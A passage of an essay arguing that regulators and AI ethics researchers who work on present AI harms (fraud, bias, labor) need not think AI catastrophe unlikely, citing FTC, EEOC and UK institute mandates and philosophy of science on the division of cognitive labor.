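# Institutional division of labor as a reason AI ethics researchers prioritize present harms

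## What the defense says and which inference it answers

AI ethics and AI safety are overlapping fields that address the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). AI ethics is research and advocacy on bias, fairness, labor, privacy and accountability in AI systems, mostly those already in use. Its practitioners study present harms, meaning injuries and injustices that AI systems are causing now, such as discriminatory decisions, fraud and exploitative data work. AI safety is research and policy work on preventing severe failures or misuse of advanced AI, including loss of control, although many papers under this label concern ordinary reliability. Much of the public argument about AI safety concerns catastrophic risk, which is the chance that AI causes mass death, permanent loss of human control or, at the extreme, human extinction.

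Many scholars, regulators and civil-society groups work on present harms and not on catastrophic risk. Some readers infer that these people must think a catastrophe very unlikely. The division-of-labor defense is that they work on present harms because of their mandates and expertise, and that other people are there to deal with catastrophe. The two readings differ about these people's credence in a catastrophe (the probability they assign to it) and about how much one can infer about that credence from their work.

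### Lina Khan's answer

Lina Khan chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces competition and consumer protection law, when she appeared on the New York Times technology podcast *Hard Fork* in November 2023 (*Personalized GPTs Are Here + F.T.C. Chair Lina Khan on A.I. Competition*). She said she was grateful that existential risk, roughly the risk that AI ends humanity or permanently ruins its future, was "not my job", and turned instead to voice-cloning scams and automated discrimination.

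Her other appearances fit that answer. Eight days before the episode came out, speaking at Stanford, she told the industry that "there is no exemption from the [antitrust] laws on the books" (Crawford 2023, *FTC Chair Lina Khan Delivers a Warning to Big Tech About A.I*). In July 2026, a year and a half after she had left the agency, the economist Paul Krugman asked her what the FTC had been doing about AI (Krugman 2026, *Lina Khan on AI and More*). She said her staff had gone through the AI supply chain layer by layer, from chips and cloud computing up to models and apps, looking for places where one firm could shut out the rest. They had warned companies that changing their terms of service retroactively to train models on customers' emails could be illegal. They had also seen growing complaints about callers who use a cloned voice to pose as a grandchild in distress and get a grandparent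 to wire thousands of dollars.

Extinction did not come up in that conversation, but this is weak evidence, since Krugman had invited her to talk about competition policy. The conversation does suggest that the FTC's mandate was only part of the explanation, because by 2026 she no longer held the office and was still talking about market power.

Public tallies put Khan's probability of doom at about 15 percent, though they give no date, time span or definition for it. That would place her among people known for worrying about AI. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at the AI company Anthropic, puts the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 percent. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has said 10 to 20 percent and Elon Musk as much as 20. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said 25,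 though his figure was for things going "really, really badly", which is a looser outcome than extinction. These estimates measure different things, so the differences between them are not meaningful. Still, an official who gives catastrophe something like 15 percent and spends her working days on mergers and phone scams shows that a low ranking does not always mean a low credence.

### The inference

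Spelled out, the reasoning that the defense is supposed to answer goes like this:

1. These people work on present harms and give catastrophic risk little or no attention.
2. Anyone who gave catastrophe a serious probability would put it at or near the top, because so much is at stake.
3. So these people must give catastrophe a very low probability.

The inference depends mainly on its second step, which has some intuitive force. A person who thought a building had a 15 percent chance of falling down would not spend the morning on a noise complaint. Similarly, even a small chance of billions of deaths seems like it should take priority over a scam.

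People don't infer from a dermatologist's appointments that she thinks heart attacks are rare. She trained to treat skin, the clinic hired her to do it, and there is a cardiologist down the hall. Any one of these facts could explain her appointments, regardless of how common heart attacks are. The comparison might fail for AI, however, because cardiology has wards, licensing and a long record of treating patients. Whether AI ethics researchers who leave catastrophe to others can rely on anything comparable is an open question.

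The inference does have some support from people who know the field well. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) wrote *Views on AI aren't binary* to ease the quarrel between the two communities, so they had good reason to play down the differences. Yet they call the credence that each side gives to out-of-control AI "arguably one of the root differences" between them. On their account, people in AI ethics consider such an outcome negligibly probable in the foreseeable future, if it is possible at all, and this disagreement contributes to later ones about urgency and money.

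Some critics of extinction talk say outright that they consider extinction unlikely. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* calls extinction from a rogue AI "an extremely unlikely scenario", points to physical limits that such a system would have to overcome, and puts suffering from existing and soon-to-exist technologies first. Readers don't need to infer this view from anyone's job, because the essay gives the low probability as a reason for ranking extinction lower. Defending the essay by saying that its writers merely had other duties would misrepresent their position.

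Bristow and colleagues, though, describe a community, based on a literature that includes opinion pieces and social media posts rather than a poll. Such a general tendency is weak evidence about a given regulator or professor, and the same paper is largely a warning against drawing conclusions about individuals from their group.

### Two labels and the people they miss

Bristow and colleagues describe and criticize a stereotype in which an AI ethics person cares mainly about social harms, traces them to prejudice and inequality, and dismisses recent claims about AI progress as hype. Their counterpart cares mainly about extinction, sees the problem as technical, and believes the claims about progress. Anyone who accepts this stereotype will almost automatically infer from a person's job title how likely that person thinks catastrophe is.

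Positions on whether AI will soon do most economically useful work, on open-source models or on the power of large companies may correlate with the divide, but many people hold combinations that fit neither stereotype. Other groups fall outside both camps, including security professionals, open-source developers, regulators and accelerationists, who want AI to move faster. The essay *AI Risks* (2023) also distinguishes several factions by whether they describe the dangers in terms of safety, ethics, security or economics. A researcher can also share the concerns of both camps. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) gives the example of Sam Bowman, who signed the 2023 public statement calling extinction risk from AI a global priority and has also done research on algorithmic bias. Someone who inferred from his bias papers alone that he dismissed extinction risk would have been wrong.

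The labels "safety" and "ethics" are useful for describing kinds of work, but they are unreliable for describing people, and even more so for describing what people believe. Bristow and colleagues object that using "safety" only for extinction implies that a biased policing system is not a safety issue for the people it misjudges. The label "ethics" is also misleading, since concern for distant generations is an ethical view too. Ahmed (2023), in *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?*, made a similar complaint about the UK government's AI Safety Summit of November 2023. She wrote that people had already lost state benefits because of AI errors, and refugees had lost asylum claims because their testimony was mistranslated, but that the summit's idea of safety excluded such harms.

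### The three claims

The division-of-labor defense is a reconstruction from remarks like Khan's and seems to have no single author. It consists of three claims that a person can make separately: my mandate is elsewhere, my skills are elsewhere, and others are handling it.

The mandate claim is the simplest: people mostly do the task that a law, charter, employer or funder has given their institution. If Congress tells an agency to police unfair business practices, the agency's chair will spend her time on them whether she puts the chance of catastrophe at 15 percent or at one in a million. How much a regulator's legal powers actually limit its choices is a separate question. The claim is weaker for people who have more freedom to choose their work. A tenured professor who picks her own topics can't say that a charter made her study hiring algorithms. The claim also doesn't explain why someone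 with a strict job description took that job.

The argument about skills relies on comparative advantage, which means being relatively better at one task than at another, compared with other people who could do them. Someone can have this advantage and still be competent at the other task. A consumer lawyer might contribute well to rules for advanced AI but do more good by pursuing voice-cloning fraud, if few others can pursue it as well as she does. The history of the two fields gives the argument some support. Bristow and colleagues trace AI ethics to work on algorithmic bias, machine ethics, critical theory and the social study of science and technology, while they trace the alignment side of AI safety to mid-twentieth-century problems in control theory. A sociologist of welfare systems can't simply switch to the mathematics of controlling an autonomous agent.

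She might not need to, however. The same paper lists much common ground, including support for many of the same policy proposals and a belief that companies do not take responsibility seriously enough. The skills of AI ethics carry over rather well to work on catastrophic risk that consists of auditing, liability or corporate accountability, so "my skills are elsewhere" is a weaker reason for not doing that work than for not doing technical research.

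A reader can check a mandate in a statute and a skill in a list of publications, but "others are handling it" is a claim about what other people are doing and how well. The claim varies in strength. Khan's "not my job" suggests that the job is somebody's, but leaves open whose it is and whether they do it well. The strong version is a claim of adequate coverage, meaning that there is enough competent work and authority elsewhere to keep the risk at an acceptable level. If a researcher honestly but mistakenly believes this, her belief still explains her choice of work but does less to justify it.

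The closest thing to a published statement of this part of the defense is a recommendation. Bristow and colleagues propose "holistic institutions", in which differences over priorities "can be resolved organizationally" by giving different concerns to different teams or departments, for instance within one government. The design is sensible, and someone working in such an institution could say "others are handling it" and name the team responsible. But the proposal does not show that the team for catastrophic risk exists, or that it has the staff and powers it would need.

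If all three claims hold for a researcher, her choice of work is no longer evidence that she has a low credence in catastrophe, or is at least much weaker evidence, because she would probably have made the same choice with a high one. She may still think the whole scenario is nonsense, even if she also has a mandate for present harms, the right training for them, and excellent colleagues working on catastrophe. To find out, one would have to ask her or read what she has written.

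Besides jobs and probabilities, values are another possible explanation. Bristow and colleagues say that the two communities differ in their values "independently of the probability they assign" to catastrophe. In their view, alignment research mostly expresses a utilitarian concern for the greatest number of people, including future generations, while work in AI ethics expresses egalitarian or prioritarian values, which put first the claims of those who are worst off or carry most of the burdens. Someone with prioritarian values might rank a benefits system that cuts off poor families above a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, even with a free choice of topic and no colleagues to rely on. This also answers the inference, but it isn't part of the defense because it doesn't depend on a division of labor.

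### What "prioritizing" can mean

Much of the confusion comes from the verb "prioritize." "She prioritizes present harms" can describe what she works on, what her institution works on, or what she thinks society should work on. The defense may succeed for only some of these meanings.

The division-of-labor defense is strongest when it explains a person's own work. Mandate and skills bear directly on what someone works on, and most people would accept "I'm a discrimination lawyer" as a full answer to why someone litigates discrimination.

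An institution's priorities depend mostly on its mandate and less on its leader's private beliefs. Those beliefs still matter somewhat, because a chair with several lawful options decides which cases to bring first. But an agency's work is poor evidence of what its staff believe, since hundreds of people with very different views of catastrophe could work on the same fraud cases.

A researcher's job description can't justify a ranking of problems for society as a whole. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) makes such a ranking in reply to the extinction statement that Bowman signed, which had set AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. The paper was "not convinced" that reducing the risk of a rogue AI is a global priority at all, and held that other AI risks "are as important, and are much more urgent." If society lacks people with the right skills to work on a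 problem, it can train some. The division-of-labor defense can still support the ranking by arguing that so much work is already being done on catastrophic risk that one more researcher would now make a greater difference on present harms. That is a factual claim about how well the world has catastrophic risk covered, and it needs evidence.

The essay argues instead that careless or malicious people with AI could do whatever damage a rogue system could, and much sooner. It grants that recent advances have perhaps raised the probability that some future system wipes out humanity. Values, probability, timing and the most likely route to harm are all proper grounds for a social ranking, and readers can dispute each on its merits.

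In practice, speakers shift between these senses, often within a single use of "we". In "We should focus on the harms in front of us", the word may mean a laboratory, a profession or a country. Khan was talking about her own job and, by extension, her agency's. She did not advise Congress on whether to fund someone else to work on extinction risk. A researcher who makes the distraction argument, that attention to catastrophic risk takes attention or resources from present harms, goes further and makes a claim about how other people should spend their time. She can't defend that claim by saying that catastrophic risk is outside her own job.

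## How mandates decide what an institution works on

A legislature passes a statute that fixes an institution's jurisdiction, meaning the conduct and parties it may act on. Complaints then draw the staff toward some problems within that jurisdiction, and the budget limits how many they can pursue.

### From Section 5 to a case

The FTC works largely from Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" (quoted in the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy*, 2026). The agency also polices unfair methods of competition. These powers reach most of the US economy, but a case needs a business, something it did or said, and people it misled or hurt. The agency's AI cases fit that pattern. In comments for the think tank TechFreedom, Sayyed (2026) lists actions against IntelliVision, Workado, DoNotPay, which sold an automated legal service,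 and Evolv Technologies, which sells weapons scanners. All of them were over misleading claims about how well an AI product worked.

The FTC cannot sue anyone over a general fear that AI will one day escape human control. But if a developer advertised, without evidence, that its safeguards made loss of control impossible, the agency could presumably treat the advertisement like a false claim about a scanner. The case would concern the advertisement, so the FTC's lawyers would not have to decide how likely the disaster was.

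Complaints strongly influence which cases an agency takes up next. Khan told Krugman that her agency's investigations into AI competition grew out of what people in the market were reporting, and that it had received "thousands upon thousands" of complaints about subscriptions that were hard to cancel. A grandparent who wired money to a scammer using a cloned voice can file a complaint, but nobody can file one about human extinction, so an agency that relies on complaints will work mostly on present harms.

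Complaints are an uneven guide even to present harms. New York City has required bias audits of AI hiring tools since July 2023. According to the National Law Review's *The Federal Government Quietly Removed Its AI Hiring Guidance* (2026), the city department that enforces the rule received two complaints in two years. State auditors who looked at 32 employers' websites found at least 17 possible violations that the department had missed. A job applicant usually can't tell that software rejected her, whereas a fraud victim can see the empty account. An agency's apparent priorities therefore partly reflect how easily people notice each harm.

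Limited budgets further narrow what an institution works on. SIEPR's *FTC's Lina Khan warns Big Tech over AI* reports that Khan, in a 2023 speech at Stanford, lamented the high cost of taking antitrust cases to court. The FTC had recently sued Amazon with 17 states and had lost other big cases. It probably had few lawyers to spare for a harm that no court had yet recognized.

### Four agencies and a joint statement

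In April 2023 Chopra, Clarke and colleagues, the heads of four federal bodies, explained in *Joint Statement on Enforcement Efforts Against Discrimination and Bias in Automated Systems* how their laws applied to automated decisions. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) had told lenders that a credit model's complexity was no defense for breaking the law. The Justice Department's Civil Rights Division had told a federal court that the Fair Housing Act covers software that screens tenants. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) had explained how disability law applies to hiring algorithms. The FTC had made companies destroy algorithms that they had trained on data they should not have collected.

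The signatories noted that the statement created no new rights or obligations and that nobody could enforce it. It described powers the agencies already had. The statement does not mention catastrophic risk, but this is almost no evidence of what the four officials believed about AI catastrophe, because the statement was about discrimination and none of the laws it covers deals with loss of control.

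Much of this work has since stopped, although the civil rights statutes behind it are still in force. In January 2025 the EEOC removed its AI guidance from its website, which TechTarget reported was a response to the withdrawal of Biden-era executive orders on AI. The National Law Review found in March 2026 that the pages were still missing, while Title VII, the 1964 law against employment discrimination, applied to hiring software as before. The agency's official enforcement plan through 2028 still listed AI as a priority, but its chair, Andrea Lucas, had announced her own priorities, which did not include AI.

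A larger change concerned disparate impact, the legal doctrine that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, even if nobody intended them. The doctrine matters a great deal for algorithms because intent is hard to prove when software does the sorting. An April 2025 executive order, quoted in the National Law Review, directed agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of laws to the extent that they rest on it. That September, Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Close Workers’ Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025) reported on an internal memo telling EEOC staff to close nearly every pending charge that alleged only unintentional discrimination. In April 2026, the CFPB issued a rule ending its own use of disparate impact in lending cases, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026). The bureau's website now labels its press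 release on the joint statement, *Automated Systems and Advanced Technology Not an Excuse for Lawbreaking Behavior*, as archived content.

The EEOC's work changed over one winter, but its investigators presumably had not concluded that hiring software had become fair. Inferring their beliefs from their 2026 caseload would therefore probably be a mistake, which supports the defense. But the statutes had not changed either, so they alone do not determine which cases the agency pursues. In practice, an agency's mandate also includes the instructions of whoever appoints its leaders.

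### Rights authorities in the European Union

*Article 77* of the EU AI Act gives new powers to existing national authorities that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and data protection regulators. They may obtain information about AI systems where this is "necessary for effectively fulfilling their mandates within the limits of their jurisdiction." If the documents don't settle whether someone has broken fundamental rights law, the authority can ask for technical tests of a high-risk system. The law firm CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* counts 208 fundamental rights bodies on the published list.

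A 2026 amendment to the EU AI Act, the Digital Omnibus on AI, broadened rights authorities' access to information. They previously had access to documentation about a listed set of high-risk uses. They can now request any information they need from the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that supervises AI products, which must get it from the company if necessary. Their access is still limited to their existing mandates.

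An equality body that suspects a recruitment tool of rejecting older applicants can therefore demand the tool's documentation and, if that is not enough, a test. To investigate whether a model could deceive its operators, the body's staff would first have to connect the question to discrimination law. Appealing to the right to life, which is one of the EU's fundamental rights, would only help a body that already had the job of protecting life, because Article 77 leaves each body's tasks unchanged.

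Even the access can exist only in theory. By June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, only nine of the 27 member states had clearly designated the supervisory authorities the Act requires, and six had designated none. An official in one of those six states might spend her time on ordinary complaints for reasons unrelated to her views on AI.

### The British institute that dropped bias

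The United Kingdom has the opposite kind of institution, one that works on severe risks and leaves bias to others, although its initial plans included bias. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), listed four areas for the new body's first tests of advanced AI: capabilities that help criminals and attackers, impacts on society, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. Impacts on society included biased outputs and "systemic discrimination." Within eight months the AI Safety Institute had recruited Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, to lead its work on impacts on society.

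On February 14, 2025, the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025) announced that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and would study the most serious risks, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. In the same release, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the institute's work "won't change." Ten days later, in *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) told Parliament that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on." That claim is hard to reconcile with the 2023 plan, which included discrimination as a separate item alongside loss of control.

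A minister set the institute's remit, so the remit doesn't show that its staff think biased AI is improbable. People who had been studying social impacts in January had no reason to stop believing in them by March. The department also had fresh evidence that bias is common. It had paid for four projects on the subject, and DSIT's *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025) reports that all four found some bias in the systems they examined. In one, researchers asked language models to rank nearly identical CVs under different names, and found racial and gender preferences that varied with the job.

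The same restraint should apply to an equality regulator who never mentions loss of control over AI. If a remit explains why British safety researchers don't work on bias, it can also explain why she doesn't discuss this risk.

Equal treatment can still lead to different conclusions. The evidence of bias is so plentiful that one can reject the inference about the institute's staff without knowing anything else about them. But informed people disagree widely about catastrophe, so one can't tell from the regulator's narrow remit how likely she thinks it is. Assuming that she privately shares the worry would be as much of a mistake as assuming that she doesn't.

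People can also object to a remit without making any claim about beliefs. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, said he was "deeply concerned" about the change. He objected to what the government had chosen to look at.

Kyle answered such critics by appealing to a division of labor. The institute's remit was supposed to be acceptable because colleagues elsewhere were covering bias. In a letter to the chair of the parliamentary science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that his department was dealing with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance, which means checking that systems are safe and responsible to use. The challenge had a budget of just over £465,000 and ended in March 2025, the month after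 he cited it. In July 2026 the government broke up the department. UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet on the reorganization, lists the institute's move to the Cabinet Office but does not mention AI bias. The work may well continue somewhere, but one of the two programs Kyle relied on has ended and the other has lost the department that ran it.

### Discretion inside a mandate

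Khan's successor at the FTC, Andrew Ferguson, has applied the same Section 5 to quite different problems. In July 2026 the FTC (2026) proposed a policy under which AI companies that secretly steer their systems' answers toward ideological ends could be deceiving consumers. The proposal also targeted Colorado's AI Act, which, according to the National Law Review, requires reasonable care from those who use AI in important decisions such as hiring and lending. The law blog Inside Privacy (2026) notes that earlier FTC work on AI had mostly concerned misleading claims about what products could do. According to Mondaq, the agency appears to have largely stopped bringing cases against AI companies over their products' capabilities. It also set aside a settled order against Rytr, a writing assistant that it had accused of generating detailed but baseless reviews.

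The digital rights group EFF (2026) argues that the new policy exceeds the FTC's authority under Section 5. Even if a court agreed, the agency would already have spent months on the subject. The president had also ordered the policy statement, and he now has more control over the commissioners who vote on such policies. In March 2025 he fired commissioner Rebecca Slaughter, whose continued service was, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), "inconsistent with" his administration's priorities. In June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal and struck down the rule that a president needs a specific cause to remove an FTC commissioner (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, 2026).

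If "deceptive" can be read to cover a chatbot's politics, an FTC chair who feared catastrophe could probably have read it to cover that risk too. The obvious starting point is the joint statement, in which Chopra and colleagues report that the FTC had warned companies that releasing AI "before taking steps to assess and mitigate risks" may break the law. The warning, as they report it, is not limited to the risks of fraud and bias.

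Khan also read her own mandate broadly. SIEPR describes her attempt to outlaw non-compete clauses in employment contracts and quotes the complaint that her agency was reaching "far beyond its own regulatory authority." At Stanford she asked Congress for more power to recover money for defrauded consumers, a power the Supreme Court had curtailed in 2021. So she called existential risk "not my job" while trying to expand that job in other areas. Her mandate explains why a case about scams was easy to bring, but not why she chose those areas for expansion. Her expertise in competition law and the difficulty of winning a case about a harm that hasn't happened are likely reasons. A low credence in catastrophe could also produce this pattern, although the estimate attributed to her suggests otherwise.

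### Missions that people choose for themselves

Congress does not set the mandates of advocacy groups. *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) describes EPIC as a research center that opened in 1994 to draw attention to new civil liberties issues and "secure the fundamental right to privacy in the digital age for all people." That mission explains well why EPIC works on surveillance and data abuse. But EPIC's founders wrote it, and its board could presumably rewrite it. When a staff member says that catastrophe is outside the group's mission, she explains her own choice of work well but leaves open why the group keeps that mission.

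Other missions are too broad to exclude much. The Ada Lovelace Institute says it wants data and AI to work for people and society, which would include preventing a technology from killing a large part of society. The AI Security Institute says its purpose is to help "equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI." Discrimination by an advanced model would fit that description, but the minister's instruction keeps bias out of focus. When a mission is this broad, what a group works on depends on decisions its leaders make each year, and those decisions are better evidence of what they think is important than the mission statement is.

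Groups that choose their own agenda sometimes reach severe risks through their own concerns. The AI Now Institute (2025), best known for criticizing the power of technology companies, responded to the British renaming by warning that using frontier models in defense work creates threats to national security, because the models are vulnerable to cyberattack. The institute came to this severe risk through concerns about corporate products and military buyers. The warning isn't evidence of how likely anyone there thinks loss of control is.

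University scholars fall between the regulator and the advocate. They choose their topics, but funders, hiring committees and peer reviewers influence their choices. The Fairness Innovation Challenge drew 75 applications and paid for four, according to The Open University, one of the winners. The other 71 teams had also wanted to work on biased AI, and if some later dropped the subject, the most likely reason is a lack of money. Funding also draws scholars toward AI security. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* describes grants of up to £200,000, open to researchers anywhere in the world, for work that includes keeping highly capable systems under human control.

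Peer review adds to this. A department that has studied discrimination for twenty years can judge a paper on hiring algorithms but may have nobody who can judge one on deceptive AI agents. Switching topics is therefore risky for a young researcher without tenure, and the pressure to stay is almost as strong as a mandate.

### If the mandate widened tomorrow

One way to judge how much a mandate determines what an institution works on is to ask whether the institution would take up catastrophic AI risk if a legislature, funder or board added it to the mandate.

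A fair test has to give the institution money and staff along with the new task. New York's hiring law gave a city department a clear duty, and the department still missed most of what the auditors found. With the resources in place, one would check whether the institution hired people who can test models for dangerous capabilities, opened cases, and set aside part of its discretionary budget for the subject, or left the new power unused.

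The British institute has undergone something like this test in reverse. When its remit included social impacts, it hired a research director for them. This suggests that the institute follows its mandate, and that its security remit is a good explanation of what its staff do now. But this is one case, and the institute was new and growing fast. An equality body with decades of settled practice might respond more slowly to a new mandate.

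For most AI ethics institutions, nobody has tested whether a different mandate would change their priorities, so the evidence has to come from smaller choices. A regulator's requests to its legislature are useful because they show which limits frustrate its leaders. Khan asked for the power to get people's money back. If she had asked for authority over dangerous models, that would have been strong evidence that only her mandate kept her from working on them. The fact that she didn't is weaker evidence for the opposite view, because officials tend to ask for what they might get. Answers to public consultations would also help, as would the topics scholars choose once they have tenure or an unconditional grant.

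If an institution took up a task newly added to its mandate, that would show that the old mandate had kept it from doing the work. Its staff might still think the task absurd, since people carry out instructions they disagree with. If the institution neglected the task, it might lack the skills, have a different view of whose claims come first, or think catastrophe unlikely, and its inaction alone would not show which.

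A mandate may also reflect a belief about how likely a risk is. Kyle justified the security remit partly by citing a warning that danger may come "from the models themselves," and said the country must not ignore such risks. The institute's instructions therefore rest partly on a judgment about probability and stakes, and its researchers act on that judgment whether or not they share it. Similarly, if the founders of an accountability group thought extinction was a fantasy and left it out of the mission, a later employee can truthfully say that she doesn't work on it because of the mission, but the original cause is still the founders' belief that it was unlikely.

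The date of a mandate gives some indication of whether it reflects an opinion about AI. Congress had no opinion about AI when it created the FTC in 1914. A group that wrote its mission after the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI had probably heard that warning and decided how to respond to it.

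## What a choice of work reveals about a person's probability of catastrophe

No institutional mandate determines what a tenured professor works on, so if she chooses present harms, an observer may suspect that she thinks catastrophe is unlikely. The strength of this evidence depends on her skills, her goals and what her colleagues are working on. Philosophers of science have studied for decades how colleagues influence a researcher's choice of topic.

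### Ten researchers who share a belief

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, asked whether scientists who all follow the evidence might serve science badly as a group. In his fable, chemists want to know the structure of a very important molecule, and they can either use X-ray crystallography or guess and build models. Everybody agrees that crystallography gives an individual chemist the better chance, so every chemist uses it. "They are still working on the problem," he writes, because only model-building happens to work for this molecule.

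Suppose, for example, that ten researchers all assign a probability of 0.7 to approach A being right and 0.3 to approach B. If n people work on the right approach, they succeed with probability 1 − 0.5^n, so one person has a 50 percent chance, two have a 75 percent chance, and each further person halves the remaining chance of failure. Work on the wrong approach achieves nothing.

With all ten people on A, the group succeeds with probability 0.7 × (1 − 0.5^10), or 0.699. With six on A and four on B, the probability is 0.7 × (1 − 0.5^6) + 0.3 × (1 − 0.5^4), or 0.970. Moving four people from A to B lowers the chance of success through A by about one percentage point and adds 28 points through B.

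Kitcher gives a general formula for returns that diminish in this way. The best number of people on A is (kN + ln p_A − ln p_B) / 2k, where N is the size of the workforce, p_A and p_B are the prospects of the two approaches, and k measures how quickly an approach responds to extra workers. In the example, k is ln 2 and the answer is 5.6, or six people in practice. Everyone should work on A only if the odds in its favor are extremely high. With ten researchers, the odds must be higher than 512 to 1, so even a group that is 99 percent sure of A should assign at least one person to B.

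All ten of these researchers favor A, but an observer who inferred their beliefs from their assignments would conclude that four favor B. Kitcher separates believing a theory from pursuing it, a distinction he takes from the philosopher Larry Laudan, but he thinks a lone inquirer who wants the truth should normally pursue the theory she believes. Working on a theory she considers inferior starts to make sense only when she is one of many inquirers and others are working on the better one.

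Real scientists are less detached than the ten in the example. Kitcher's cases include the geologist Alexander du Toit, who kept developing the theory of continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move a continent. Geology benefited from having a few people like him. But du Toit also argued for the theory, so anyone who inferred his belief from his work would have been right. The example of the ten scientists proves only that people who share a belief can do different work, not that a person's work is usually no evidence of what they believe.

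Kitcher's problem also differs from the one about AI because his chemists are after a single answer, and he assumes for simplicity that only one method can deliver it. Biased hiring software and loss of control over AI can both be real problems, so the 0.7 and 0.3 can't stand for the chances that each exists. The effect of diminishing returns still carries over. A researcher can leave the problem she considers gravest to other people because one more person would add little there. She then needs some belief about what those people are doing, though how well they must be doing it is a separate question.

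### How rewards spread people out

Kitcher first imagines a philosopher-monarch who assigns scientists to projects. Nobody has that power over AI research, but Kitcher also describes a community whose members spread out across different methods without orders. They are egoists who want a prize, and everyone working on the successful method has an equal chance of winning it.

When all ten researchers work on A, each has about a 7 percent chance of winning the prize. The first to switch to B has a 15 percent chance, because she is the only one working on it. Others follow until seven people are on A and three are on B, at which point nobody gains by moving, and nobody has changed their mind about which approach is more likely to be right. The group now succeeds with probability 0.957, which is slightly below the best possible result and far above the 0.699 it had with everyone on A.

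Science has a reward of roughly this kind in the priority rule, which gives the first person to make a discovery nearly all the credit, however close the others were. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, explains the rule as a way to distribute effort among research programs so that society benefits as much as possible. If a second discovery of the same thing is worth little, it makes sense to give little credit for it, and researchers then have a reason to avoid crowded research programs.

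The device has known faults. In *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013), Strevens himself examines how a program can end up with far more researchers than it should have. In *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017), Romero argues that the priority rule systematically discourages people from the useful work of repeating earlier experiments, since the second person to get a result gets almost no credit.

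These faults matter for AI because research on present harms and research on catastrophic risk don't compete for a single prize. A researcher who exposes a biased benefits system can publish the finding, but one who helps avert a catastrophe may never be able to show that it would have happened. So there is little reason to expect that academic rewards have divided researchers sensibly between the two fields. Those rewards still weaken the link between a professor's topic and her beliefs.

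A researcher may also stay where she is because nobody would move with her. Kitcher considers approaches that need a critical mass, so that returns are low at first, then rise quickly and finally level off. Suppose that in the earlier example an approach needs four workers to reach its full chance of success, and that by his formula one worker achieves only 16 percent of that chance and two achieve half. If all ten work on A, each has a 7 percent chance of the prize. One who switched to B alone would have less than 5 percent, so nobody moves, although a split of six and four would make success certain. Two who switched together would have 7.5 percent each. Kitcher concludes that laboratory directors who can move their whole group may help a field overcome this problem.

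A sociologist who considered moving to catastrophic risk could be in the same position. A department of fifteen could do useful work on it, but alone she might have no collaborators, no shared data and no journal that would publish her papers. Her decision to stay in her field would then reflect the lack of colleagues to work with on catastrophic risk.

### The dispute over mavericks

The argument so far requires people to work on different things, but they can all choose in the same way. In *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg and Muldoon (2009) argued more boldly that a scientific community also does better when its members choose in different ways. They simulated scientists moving over a grid of 10,201 squares. Each square represented a research approach, and its height represented the importance of what that approach would reveal. Most of the grid was flat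 and worthless, and the rest formed two hills.

Some of the simulated scientists were followers, who preferred squares that others had already explored, and the rest were mavericks, who avoided those squares. Ten mavericks found both peaks 99 percent of the time, after 80 rounds on average, while ten followers never found both. When Weisberg and Muldoon added ten mavericks to 400 followers, the community explored 28 percent of the valuable ground instead of 17 percent. They inferred that mavericks help followers get unstuck. Because they also expected being a maverick to have significant drawbacks, they recommended having a few mavericks among many followers.

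In *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015) reported errors in the computer code. The program for followers used "greater than or equal to" where it should have used "greater than," so a follower on flat ground treated the square it had just left as a worthwhile destination and moved back and forth between two squares for the rest of the simulation. When Alexander and colleagues corrected the mistake, 100 followers explored 23 percent of the valuable ground without mavericks and 21 percent alongside 50 mavericks. The whole improvement from adding mavericks came from the mavericks' own exploring. In some runs, a population that all used one well-designed strategy did better than the mavericks.

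Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, blamed implausible design choices in the original model and built another in which a mixture of explorers and followers does help under certain conditions. Alexander and colleagues doubt that models of this type can settle the question, because the answer depends on the shape of the landscape, which nobody knows for a real science.

Alexander and colleagues distinguish "epistemic coordination", in which people work on different projects, from "cognitive diversity", in which they have different reasons for choosing them. The coding errors in the 2009 simulation undermine an argument for cognitive diversity, but the division-of-labor defense requires only coordination. Alexander and colleagues think coordination has obvious benefits, since it avoids duplicated work, makes large projects manageable and uses people's unequal talents.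 Someone who claimed that cautious ethicists and speculative safety researchers make each other more productive would need better evidence than that simulation.

Kitcher's example ignores differences in talent, so any of the ten could go to B. In *Diversity and the division of cognitive labor*, a review of several such models, Muldoon argued that many of the benefits of divided labor come from differences between people. Those differences matter most when the question is about one particular researcher.

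### A ceiling on one person's credence

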